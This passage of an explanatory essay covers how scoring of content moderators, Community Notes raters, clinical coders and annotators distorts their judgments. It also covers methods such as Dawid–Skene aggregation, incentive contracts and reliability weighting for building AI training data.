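A moderator whose long-run agreement rate is exactly the 95% target therefore misses it in about 52% of weeks, and has a 5% chance of meeting it four weeks in a row. With 60 audits a week, three disagreements give a score of exactly 95%, which meets the target, so the same moderator misses it in only 35% of weeks.

Auditors make mistakes too. If a moderator and an auditor each apply the policy correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they agree on a yes-or-no decision 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Even a moderator who never made a mistake would average only 95%. So a site could score in the low 90s even if its moderators were as accurate as its auditors. This may not have happened in Phoenix, because Facebook's second check could have caught many of the auditors' errors.

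Moderators could appeal against a mark, which they called "getting the point back". In the example with 55 audits, a moderator who won back one point every week would miss the target in 30% of weeks instead of 52%, so it made sense to appeal against almost everything. Cognizant later required an in-house policy expert to approve each appeal before it went to the auditor. Some moderators also lobbied auditors in person, which was against the rules. One former auditor said that people had tried to intimidate him in the car park five or six times in a year. If auditors gave in to this pressure, the site's accuracy score would rise without anyone moderating better.

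Moderators often could not tell which rule to apply. Besides the written policies, they received almost daily guidance on an internal network that ranked posts by engagement, so old instructions could appear above new ones. Six current and former employees told Newton they had made mistakes because of an outdated post. During the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers told moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up.

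Cognizant managers also discouraged staff from taking questions to Facebook, so people at the site made up their own rules. Three former moderators said a team leader had decided to allow images of choking unless the fingers depressed the skin. If moderators and auditors at a site follow a rule like this, they will agree with one another, and a moderator who applies the official policy correctly will lose points.

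Facebook (2018) said that reviewers had no quotas and that their pay did not depend on how much they reviewed. Newton found no formal quota either, but managers expected an explanation when a moderator who could handle 400 posts a day dropped into the 200s. Asking an expert about a difficult post left moderators less time to review others.

Newton's evidence comes from a few people at one site, most of whom used pseudonyms. A Facebook spokesperson said their stories did not reflect most contractors' daily experience, and five workers whom Newton met with their boss present said they felt safe and supported. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), an outside advisory group found the accuracy audit well designed, "if executed as described". That is compatible with Newton's account, which is largely about how the contractor carried out the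 audit and how people reacted to it. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, published the same year, Osofsky announced regular audits of contractors and pointed to an anonymous hotline. These measures dealt more with how contractors treated their staff than with whether the accuracy score was fair.

Distorted decisions can also affect the AI systems trained on them. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. If reviewers protect their scores by applying a rule their site invented, the classifier learns that rule.

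### What platforms disclose about reviewer quality now

Platforms still recheck samples of their reviewers' decisions. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls*, updated in November 2024, says these audits also help find gaps in the policies and that reviewers have a tool for giving feedback on the policies. It does not say how many decisions Meta audits, what score reviewers must reach or what happens if they fall short.

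The Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* describes checking quality by counting successful appeals and by "reverse" sampling, which puts reference cases into the ordinary queue. The guide warns that a whole office can make the same mistake, for example because it never received a training update.

EU law requires platforms to tell the public more about automated moderation than about human moderators. According to the European Commission, platforms must report the accuracy and error rates of their automated systems. For human moderators, Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* mentions only a requirement to report their number. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports that TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions from the second half of 2025 as accurate.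 If human reviewers confirmed those decisions, the figure measures how often they agreed with the system, and its reliability depends on theirs.

The reports are also hard to compare. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports in the EU's common format from the eight largest social media platforms. All eight had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Outsiders therefore can't use the reports to tell whether moderators' scores measure accuracy any better than they did in Phoenix.

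### Community Notes after disagreement became costly

People can conform to protect their standing as well as their pay. On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. In September 2022, Twitter introduced a score called Rating Impact, which new contributors had to raise from zero to five before they could write notes. As Social Media Today explains, the score rises when a contributor's rating matches the status a note later reaches, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. Contributors could also lose the right to write notes if at least three of their last five ended up "not helpful".

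Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied what happened next, using X's public data and code. X predicts each rating with the formula

rating = μ + h + i + f × g

where μ is a constant, h is the rater's general generosity and i is how helpful the note is to people of all viewpoints. The rater's viewpoint is f and the note's is g, so f × g is high when they match. X displays a note if i is at least 0.4, which makes it hard for one camp to push through a note that only it likes.

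The researchers took 1 October 2022 as the start of the new rule:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raters on the majority side | 58.4% | 63.1% |
| Raters on the minority side | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| Correlation between viewpoint match and rating, same 1,202 raters | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Notes on contested topics that ended up "helpful" | 6.1% | 12.6% |
| Notes on other topics that ended up "helpful" | 6.2% | 19.9% |
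| Prediction error (mean squared) in the same week | 0.049 | 0.106 |
| Prediction error one week ahead | 0.093 | 0.163 |

Minority raters moved towards the majority, and raters' viewpoints predicted their ratings less well. Among posts with new notes, the share on contested topics, such as politics and war, fell by 3.4 percentage points within 12 weeks. Minority raters turned away from these topics by 7.5 points more than other raters did. Prediction error rose by 117% for same-week predictions and by 76% for predictions one week ahead.

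To explain this, Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who wants to report an honest opinion, r, but also to match the expected consensus, m. The rater loses satisfaction with the square of the distance from each, and ρ is the weight on honesty. The best report is then

a = ρr + (1 − ρ)m

Suppose a worker at the refund company is 90% in favour of a refund but expects the auditor to be only 30% in favour. If ρ is 0.25, the worker's report is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%, so the worker would refuse the refund despite privately favouring it.

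The researchers prove that if raters are honest (ρ = 1), X's method finds each note's true helpfulness once there are enough notes and raters. If raters conform, the estimate for at least one note stays wrong however much data X collects, and the method also mistakes some moderate members of the minority for members of the majority. The proofs assume that people conform more on contested topics. The researchers did not measure ρ, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis.

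The before-and-after comparison can't show that the new rule caused the changes. When Twitter announced the rule, it also promised more contributors and wider display of notes. Twitter relaxed its definition of "helpful" around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company in late October. An influx of raters with short histories could raise prediction error even if nobody conformed.

Newcomers could also change the scale on which X measures everyone's viewpoint. To check, the researchers compared raters who had joined before October with those who joined between October and January. The minority's share fell from 31.4% to 24.8% among the earlier raters, but only from 50.3% to 49.5% among the newcomers. That fits the conformity explanation, but the newcomers worked under the new rule too, so they are not a true control group. With a 2025 version of X's code, the share fell by only 3.0 points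 among the earlier raters.

The results on contested topics depend on how the researchers sorted notes by topic. They tried three automated methods, which agreed on only 10.9% of the notes that all three had classified. But the results were similar when they measured controversy by how far a note's viewpoint was from the centre. The study makes conformity plausible but doesn't show how much of the change conformity explains. Twitter could have measured this by first applying the rule to a random half of contributors.

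Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how predictable they are instead of by how often they match the outcome. The platform would first fit the formula above and measure how far each rating falls from the predicted value. It would then fit the formula again, weighting each rater by 1/σ², where σ² is that rater's average squared distance. This reduces the influence of erratic raters but not of those who consistently disagree with the majority.

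On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this reduced the average error of predictions one week ahead by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The larger drop in median error suggests that it helped most with ratings that were already fairly easy to predict. The researchers prove that their weights are the most precise of their kind, but the proof assumes that raters are honest, and they leave open whether the weights would make raters more honest.

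Workers can also be stable without being accurate. Suppose again that workers at Site C approve 90% of borderline refunds and the others 30%, regardless of the details of each request. The variance of their decisions is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at Site C and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 elsewhere, so each worker at Site C gets about 2.3 times the weight. The method subtracts each worker's general leniency first, so the extra weight would not push every answer towards a refund. But it would give workers at Site C the most influence over which requests deserve a refund, even though they distinguish least between requests.

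A platform that stops rewarding agreement may also need another way to keep people contributing. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports that the programme had about 1.3 million contributors in November 2025 but that activity had been roughly flat for two years, probably because contributors had too little incentive to continue.

### Revenue pressure in clinical coding

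In many countries, a hospital's payment for a patient depends on the diagnosis codes it records. Upcoding means recording a more serious or better-paid condition than the patient's record supports. It can be fraud, but a coder can also do it out of habit, for example by always choosing the better-paid code when the notes are unclear. The audit of Australian hospitals described earlier found that correcting one hospital's codes would have cut funding by nearly A$8 million. Repeated errors can bring in that much money, but we can't tell from the amount whether anyone made them on purpose.

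Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, tested whether AI medical coding models made expensive errors. They compared the models' codes for 19,827 admissions to a Boston hospital with the codes the hospital had recorded. The six main models were trained on the hospital's earlier admissions. The best reached an F1 of only 0.59, though newer models may do better.

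The most common error was adding a code related to one the hospital had recorded. These extra codes made up 33–36% of each model's errors, but they did not favour codes linked to higher payments. When the researchers divided codes into four groups by the typical payment for admissions that included them, the best model's extra codes were spread almost evenly, from 24.3% in the lowest-paying group to 25.9% in the highest.

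This is some evidence that the models did not add a revenue bias of their own. It can't show whether they learned one from the hospital, because the hospital's codes were also used to score them. Suppose the records of 20 out of 100 similar patients support a complication code, but coders record it for those 20 and eight others. A model that copies the coders assigns all 28 codes and gets a perfect score. If a model instead follows the coding standard, it assigns only the 20 supported codes, and the evaluation counts the other eight as misses, so the model appears to find only 71% of complications.

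A model might also exaggerate or remove the bias. If it adds a code whenever a coder would be more than 50% likely to add it, an unsupported code that coders add in 60% of cases of some type will appear in all of them, while one that they add in 10% will appear in none.

Developers could also bias a model towards adding codes through the way they score errors. Chen and colleagues count a missed code as 1 and an extra code as 0.5, before weighting both by revenue, because a missed code can lose money directly while an extra one only risks an audit. If p is the chance that a code belongs, leaving it out has an expected penalty of p and adding it has an expected penalty of 0.5 × (1 − p). A model trained to minimise this score would add any code with a p above one third, including many that were probably wrong. They used the score only to compare models, and the ranking stayed the same when they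 changed the weight on extra codes. But they also suggest that developers could give codes linked to higher payments more weight in training. Developers who do so should penalise overbilling at least as much as underbilling.

They also propose sending the admissions with the most money at stake to human coders. In a simulation, reviewing 20% of admissions this way cut revenue-weighted errors by 43%, while reviewing a random 20% cut them by 20%. The simulation assumed that reviewers would restore exactly what the hospital had recorded, so any upcoding in those records would count as a correction. In practice, reviewing expensive cases could catch overbilling as well as missed revenue, provided the reviewers had no stake in the result. The hospital should also keep a random sample for training and testing, or its corrections will come mostly from unusually expensive patients.

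Chen and colleagues did not examine whether the hospital's coders upcoded or whether AI coding tools raise bills in everyday use. Because of how training works, a model trained on upcoded records would tend to reproduce the upcoding. Measuring how often this happens in hospitals would require comparing billed codes with independent auditors' codes before and after a hospital adopts a tool.

### Changing what the score does to workers

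The most important remedy is to score workers against adjudicated cases instead of an auditor's opinion. Workers then lose points for following a rule their site invented and gain them for applying the standard when local opinion differs. In clinical coding, the people who adjudicate the cases should have no stake in the hospital's revenue. As with anchor cases, workers should not be able to tell these cases from ordinary ones.

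The independent bodies that hear EU users' disputes can supply some of these answers. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, rules on posts that platforms have left up as well as posts they have removed (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to Davies (2026). Users choose which decisions to dispute, so these cases are better for finding rules that a platform's reviewers all misread than for grading individual reviewers.

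A company could use weekly audits only for coaching and base decisions about jobs on a longer period. Three former moderators told Newton that coaching at Cognizant was often a pretext for getting rid of people, and workers who expect this have good reason to hide their doubts and contest every mark. At 55 audits a week, a worker would have 715 audits after 13 weeks. If the company investigated only workers who scored below 93% over that period, someone whose true rate is 95% would have about a 1% chance of being investigated, while someone whose true rate is 90% would have a more than 99% chance. If it applied the same limit to each week's audits, it would investigate the 95% worker in 30% of weeks.

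The longer period also gives the company time to find out whether several workers are making the same error. If they are, it should check the training and instructions at their site before it blames anyone.

Workers need a way to object to a rule without losing points. They could still apply the rule but mark the case as disputed and name the words at issue. The company would leave the case out of their scores until someone settles the dispute. Workers should have to object before they see the audit result, so that objecting doesn't become another way to get points back. The company should also track how many objections it upholds at each site. If a site reports no objections, its managers may be discouraging questions, as Cognizant's did.

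### Paying for measured quality

Liu and colleagues use their model of careless annotators to compare two ways of paying for quality. A threshold contract adds a fixed bonus if an annotator passes enough of n checks. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the share of checks passed. The annotator knows the contract and chooses η, the share of cases to judge carefully. Judging more cases carefully takes more effort. The company sees only the results of the checks, which the annotator passes at the match rate given earlier, (1 + cη)/2, where c measures how much passing depends on care.

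Ideally, the company would observe η and pay for it directly. Liu and colleagues calculate how much worse off the company is than this. As the number of checks grows, the gap shrinks in proportion to

threshold bonus: 1 / √(I × n × log n)

linear pay: 1 / (I × n)

where I is the amount of information that one check gives about the annotator's care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η²)

Increasing the number of checks from 50 to 200 would cut the gap to a quarter of its original size under linear pay, but only to about 43% with a threshold bonus. No contract can shrink the gap at a faster rate than linear pay does. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly the gap shrinks under each contract but not which contract is better for a particular number of checks.

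The threshold does worse than linear pay because the bonus depends so heavily on a few checks. An annotator near the threshold gains a lot from slightly more care, while one far above or below it gains almost nothing. Annotators aim a little above the threshold to be reasonably safe, but they can still miss the bonus through bad luck. In the model, annotators dislike this risk, so the company has to pay them more to accept it. Under linear pay, good and bad luck average out as the number of checks grows.

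The Phoenix figures help illustrate the difference in incentives. Suppose one contract pays a weekly bonus of $100 for agreement on at least 95% of 55 audits. Another starts from a higher base and deducts $26 for each disagreement. The expected weekly gain from improving by one percentage point is:

| Improvement in true agreement rate | Threshold bonus | Linear pay |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 86% | $0.50 | $14 |
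| 95% to 96% | $14 | $14 |
| 99% to 100% | $2 | $14 |

The threshold bonus gives the weakest workers almost no reason to improve. Linear pay still depends partly on luck when the sample is small. For a worker with a true rate of 95%, weekly pay has a standard deviation of about $42 under the linear contract and $50 under the threshold bonus, so the company should base quality pay on a month or a quarter of work instead of a week.

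The choice of checks matters as much as the contract. In the earlier examples, c was 0.36 for matters of taste and 0.92 for cases with a clear answer. At η = 0.8, one clear case gives about 13 times as much information about the worker's care as one matter of taste. A company that pays for quality should check workers with clear cases where it can, and with repeated cases for matters of taste.

Liu and colleagues' result depends on assumptions about annotators' risk and effort. If annotators don't mind risk, linear pay can reach the ideal with any number of checks. If they can choose only from a few levels of effort, a threshold bonus works better than linear pay, and its gap from the ideal shrinks exponentially as checks increase. The researchers argue that effort is a matter of degree, which seems right for most work of this kind.

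The model also leaves out much of a frontline worker's job. It holds the number of annotations fixed, so it can't show what happens when a manager wants cases closed faster. It also has no place for the waiting customer, whom a worker paid for careful corrections might neglect. And if the company pays for agreement with an auditor who follows a local rule, linear pay will reward workers for following that rule too.

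Pay for quality also competes with whatever else the worker's manager rewards. Suppose the refund company pays its workers for accuracy on adjudicated cases but renews Site B's contract according to how little the site refunds. Managers there will still want fewer refunds, and they decide who gets shifts and promotions. Before changing workers' pay, the company should remove refund totals and closing times from the targets of anyone who can influence corrections, or at least give accuracy against the standard more weight than either.

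## Combining and weighting corrections for training

Better incentives won't remove every disagreement from the log, so engineers still have to decide which corrections to use and how much weight to give each. They should first remove corrections made under a withdrawn rule, because the later steps compare workers with one another. Otherwise a worker who followed the old rule in March would look unreliable next to one who followed the new rule in June.

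The refund company's new definition of delivery affects only requests that depend on the delivery date. If those account for 400 of 10,000 old corrections, engineers can exclude those 400 and keep the rest. They should mark the 400 as excluded instead of deleting them, in case the company restores the old rule or has to explain an old decision.

### Capping a worker's or site's share

The next step is to limit how much any one worker or site contributes. *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a research competition on judging how similar stories are, capped the number of tasks each of its 12 annotators could do in a day. A company can't stop a busy agent from answering customers, but it can give that agent's corrections less weight in training.

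In the earlier example, workers at Site C make 55% of the corrections and approve 90% of borderline refunds, while the other workers approve 30%. If engineers cap Site C's share of the total weight at one third, the pooled approval rate falls from 63% to

1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 30% = 50%

Unequal weights make the estimate slightly less precise, so 1,000 corrections are now worth about 840 equally weighted ones, but 50% is still well above the 40% that the standard allows in this example. A cap limits the damage a habit can do, but it doesn't reveal whether the habit is wrong. It would reduce a busy site's influence just as much if the workers there were right.

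### The Dawid–Skene method

Engineers then have to combine the judgments on each overlap case. The simplest way is to take the majority answer, but this gives a careless worker the same vote as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that simultaneously estimates each worker's reliability and the right answers.

The method gives each worker a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix. For refunds, the table contains the chance that the worker approves when approval is right, and the chance that the worker approves when refusal is right. Anyone who knew the right answers could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the most likely answers. The method starts with neither and alternates between them:

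1. Make a first guess at the answer to each case. If two of three workers approved, for example, give approval a probability of two thirds.
2. Treat these guesses as correct and fill in each worker's table. Uncertain cases count in part, so a case with a two-thirds chance of approval counts as two thirds of an approval case. Work out how common each answer is overall in the same way.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each answer in each case.
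4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of answer t is proportional to

π(t) × c₁(t, v₁) × c₂(t, v₂) × …

where π(t) is how common answer t is overall, and c₁(t, v₁) is the chance that worker 1 gives the answer they gave, v₁, when t is right. Dividing by the sum of these products over all possible answers turns them into probabilities.

Suppose a worker who is right 90% of the time refuses a refund, and two workers who are right 60% of the time approve it. Approval and refusal were equally likely beforehand. The odds in favour of refusal are

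(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

so the probability that refusal is right is 4/5, or 0.8. A majority vote would have approved the refund. It would take six of the less accurate workers to outvote the accurate one.

Dawid–Skene does well in simulations where workers make their mistakes independently. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, simulated 12 annotators, of whom five were accurate, five mediocre and two usually wrong. With three to seven votes per item, Dawid–Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority voting did. With three votes per item, a text classifier trained on Dawid–Skene labels had an F1 of 0.973, compared with 0.956 for one trained on majority-vote labels.

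A simpler rule, used in a real price-coding system, hardly helped. It raised an annotator's weight by 0.1 for each vote that matched the consensus and lowered it by 0.1 for each that didn't, up to a maximum of 2. Anyone who agreed with the consensus more than half the time eventually reached the maximum, so accurate and mediocre annotators ended up with the same weight. With three votes per item, the results were identical to majority voting.

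Dawid–Skene needs plenty of overlap because it estimates several error rates for each worker. If workers choose between a refund, store credit and a request for proof, each worker has six. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the full method often overfits small datasets, mistaking chance patterns for real ones. A version with a single accuracy figure per worker is safer when each worker has only a few dozen overlap cases. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) points out that the method also compares answers by exact match. Two good replies to a customer rarely match word for word, so engineers would have to reduce each edited reply to the decision it contains before applying the method.

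### When most sites share the wrong habit

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the method's key assumption as the independence of workers' answers, given the right answer. Workers who share a manager or see the same draft often break this assumption. If three workers who are normally 80% accurate all send the same draft without reading it, the method calculates a 98% probability that the draft is right, even though their agreement provides no evidence of that.

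Suppose the new rule requires store credit when a neighbour accepted the parcel, but workers at Sites A and C keep giving refunds out of habit. One worker from each site judges the same 100 cases. All three are right on 60 clear cases, half of which deserve a refund. In the other 40, a neighbour accepted the parcel, and only the worker at Site B gives store credit.

Dawid–Skene starts from the majority answer, which is a refund in all 40 neighbour requests. By that standard, the workers at Sites A and C make no mistakes and the worker at Site B makes 40. The method then uses these error rates to recalculate the answers, assigns a probability of 1 to each refund being right, and stops.

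| Site | True accuracy | Accuracy according to Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 100% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 100% |

More overlap cases of the same kind would give the same result. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* describes the method as a popularity contest, and in these cases the wrong answer is the most common one.

Most recent research on shared errors is about panels of AI judges, which often make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) combined the verdicts of six AI models with a method that accounts for their shared tendencies. The method correctly judged whether a passage answered a question 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a weighted vote that assumed the models' errors were independent. On toxic comments,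 the figures were 79% and 72%. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that established ways of combining votes cannot make up for correlated errors.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether judges' errors are still correlated after accounting for the inferred answers. This can reveal a habit that a minority shares, but it would find nothing in the refund example, because the method counts the workers at Sites A and C as having made no errors. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) adds a bias for each group of annotators to the model. That suits companies with several sites, but the sites' votes still can't reveal a bias that most of them share.

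### Repairing the estimates with reference cases

Reference cases add information from outside the vote, but their effect depends on how engineers use them. Suppose experts settle ten of the 40 neighbour requests, and engineers fix those ten answers and run Dawid–Skene on all 100 cases as before. The method still gives a refund an 83% chance of being right in each of the other 30. It uses one set of error rates for all cases, so it doesn't connect the ten settled neighbour requests with the 30 open ones. Experts would have to settle 15 of the 40 before the method favoured store credit in the rest.

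It is better to measure accuracy only on the reference cases, separately for each rule. From the ten settled requests, the company would see that the worker at Site B was right every time and the workers at Sites A and C were never right. It could then relabel the refunds from Sites A and C or leave them out, and explain the rule to the workers there.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) recommends using a few tens of reference cases, up to about a hundred, that have certain answers, look like ordinary cases and follow the same distribution. For estimation tasks, such as guessing a product's price, *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of reference cases should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker who makes 2,500 corrections would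 therefore get 50 reference cases. If that worker is 90% accurate, their measured accuracy has a standard error of about four percentage points, which is enough to identify a poor worker but not to rank good ones. One worker's results are far too imprecise to break down by individual rule, so the company should pool reference cases by site to do that. Workers can also compare notes and identify the test questions in a small pool, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes, and colleagues in one office can do this easily.

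Dawid–Skene also assumes that workers' behaviour is constant, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, so a worker whose behaviour changes gets one set of error rates that fits neither the earlier period nor the later one. In *Let's agree to disagree* (Sudre, Gomez Anson and colleagues, 2019), a model that learned how each of six raters classified small brain lesions suggested that two were inconsistent, and both said they had been through clinical retraining. Leaving them out made the consensus easier to predict. But retraining may have made them more accurate than the others, so discarding their later labels could have removed the best data. Estimating reliability separately for each period would distinguish a worker's labels before a change from those after it, though each estimate would be based on fewer cases.

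### One answer or the spread of answers

Combining the workers' judgments produces a probability for each answer. Engineers can train the model on the most likely answer alone or on all the probabilities. In the second case, if three of five workers approve, the training target is 60% approval. Engineers can also train the model to predict each worker's answer separately.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) compared the first two options on datasets about logical inference, politeness and ambiguous images. Training on the spread raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3% on the inference task and made no significant difference on the others. It also brought the model's predicted spread closer to people's. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two spreads, but its results for the three datasets (32%,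 13% and 16%) average about 20%.

The spread is hard to estimate from a few votes. In an image-labelling experiment in *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026), training on the spread fitted people's answers much better than training on the majority answer when each image had about 50 votes. With only five or ten votes, showing the model one person's vote at a time, with a different vote in each round of training, worked slightly better. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh prove that picking votes at random in this way has the same objective, on average, as training on the spread. A company that fine-tunes on every worker's reply is therefore already training on the spread.

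Results in content moderation are more mixed. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects, and three native speakers of the relevant dialect judged whether each was sexist. Training on the spread of these judgments brought models closer to the annotators when the annotators disagreed, but moved them further away when all three agreed. Neither this method nor predicting each annotator separately could reliably identify the comments that annotators disagreed about. A platform therefore shouldn't rely on such a model to select the posts that need a human decision.

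Singh and colleagues argue that when people legitimately disagree, the model should be trained on the spread of their answers. That suits questions of tone, but when the standard requires one answer, the spread only measures how many workers got it wrong. If 40% of workers break the rule by refunding loyal customers, a model trained on the spread would refund about 40% of those customers at random.

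The company should keep the individual answers after combining them. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) shows that combined labels can hide the views of individuals and groups. Those views could be a company's first sign that a rule is unclear.

### Reliability weighting for preference pairs

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply Dawid–Skene to preference pairs. They allow three answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they are tied. Their method has four steps:

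1. Run Dawid–Skene to estimate each annotator's error rates and the probable answer for each pair.
2. Drop the pairs whose most likely answer is a tie.
3. Measure how far reliable annotators agree on each remaining pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity.
4. Give pairs with more agreement more weight in training.

The weighting is mild, because an evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one under the formula that was compared with other weightings.

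They tested the method on two public datasets of judgments about helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and the part of HelpSteer2 that records disagreement has 11,824 pairs. The baselines were DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, which all counted annotators equally. The results below are an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rates against older GPT-4 models. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for reply length.

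| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| MultiPref, DPO with reliability weighting | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| HelpSteer2, DPO with reliability weighting | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6% | 6.1% |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO with reliability weighting | 40.3% | 26.1% |

Across both datasets, three training methods and two base models, reliability weighting improved 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them significantly. Some of the largest gains came where ordinary training had sharply lowered scores. For example, ordinary SimPO training on HelpSteer2 cut the Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and reliability weighting recovered only part of the loss.

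Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing better pairs. For DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard score fell from 46.6% to 45.4% without the weights, and to 42.5% without the reliability estimates, which is below ordinary DPO. The estimates also raised the share of pairs classed as ties from 12% to 29% on MultiPref, and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. Dropping these pairs makes sense when training for general helpfulness, but a refund company should send them to an adjudicator, since they may be the cases where its rule is unclear.

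HelpSteer2 doesn't record who made each judgment, so Huang and colleagues treated everyone who gave the first annotation on a pair as one annotator, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. They found systematic differences between these positions, but caution that the substitution may add noise to the reliability estimates and make the gains less precise. A company can avoid this problem because its software can record which logged-in worker made each correction.

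Even when a company knows which worker made each correction, it should be careful when scoring new workers. The lowest reliability scores on MultiPref mostly belonged to annotators who had labelled very few examples. A company should start new workers' scores near the average and adjust them as evidence accumulates. These benchmarks test general helpfulness, so they do not show that reliability weighting makes a model better at following a written rule.

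### Adjusting for severity without scores

When reviewers score replies out of 100, engineers can subtract each reviewer's severity. Preference pairs and edits have no score to subtract from. For preference pairs, general harshness doesn't matter, because a worker who would mark both drafts ten points lower still prefers the same one. A leaning towards one kind of answer does matter. When one draft, y′, offers a refund and the other, y, offers store credit, engineers can add the leaning to the usual preference formula:

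chance of choosing the refund = σ( r(x, y′) − r(x, y) + b )

Here b is how much the worker or site leans towards refunds. Engineers estimate b along with the scores, then leave it out when training the assistant on the scores.

Overlap cases show how far apart the sites are, but not where zero should be. On the log-odds scale, the gap between Site C, which approves 90%, and the other sites, which approve 30%, is 3.0. If reference cases show that the standard allows 40%, Site C's leaning is +2.6 and the other sites' leaning is −0.4. Setting zero at the midpoint between the groups would then have left the model much too generous.

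The adjustment corrects the overall rate, but engineers can't use it to tell which of Site C's refunds were wrong. Suppose its workers approve every request that deserves a refund and five sixths of those that don't, which gives the 90% rate. An approval then raises the chance that a request deserved a refund only from 40% to 44%, while a refusal means that it didn't. Engineers therefore learn much more from a lenient worker's few refusals than from the many approvals.

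Engineers can adjust the size of an edit for a worker's habits because it is a number. If a worker rewrites every greeting, their usual edit size is a poor measure of the drafts' quality, and engineers can subtract it from the size of each edit. They can't adjust the edited text this way, so if a reply wrongly promises a refund, they have to leave it out, give it less weight or have someone rewrite it.

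### Limiting deliberate exaggeration

Some people may distort their feedback to influence the result. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of users who submit extreme ratings to move the overall rating towards their own view. This can work when ratings are averaged. Suppose five team leaders say what share of borderline requests the company should refund, and their honest answers are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 90%. The average is 54%. If the leader who wants 60% claims to want 90%, the average becomes exactly 60%.

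The median is 50% whether that leader reports 60% or 90%. The leader could change it only by reporting less than 50%, which would move it the wrong way. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this idea in a training method that estimates how much each person values each feature of a reply, such as politeness or generosity, and takes the median for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable values within the margin of error. The amount a person can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes.

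The drawback of a median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose five workers score from 0 to 100 how important it is for a reply to mention a product recall. Three who never deal with the product give it 0, and two who do give it 100. The average is 40 but the median is 0, so the assistant would be trained to treat the recall as unimportant. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the loss from using their method shrinks as more people take part and each makes more comparisons. But this relies on assumptions, including that a model can vary each feature independently, and in practice a more generous reply may also have to be longer.

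Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, find that the median stops encouraging honesty if people give feedback repeatedly and want their own answer to be the one chosen. They then do best by guessing what others will report. Hao and Duan instead adjust each person's weight after every round:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

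The error is the difference between the probability a person reported and the correct answer, recorded as 0 or 1. The constant α sets how fast weights change. Someone who is 70% sure that a reply is better has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 70%, but 0.30 if they claim to be certain, so exaggerating their confidence reduces their influence.

With five people and 100 weekly rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12. After ten weeks, a person whose average squared error is 0.1 would have 1.4 times the weight of someone whose error is 0.4, and after 100 weeks, 40 times the weight. The method is therefore slow to react at first, and by the end it may rely on very few people. Hao and Duan tested it only with randomly generated preferences.

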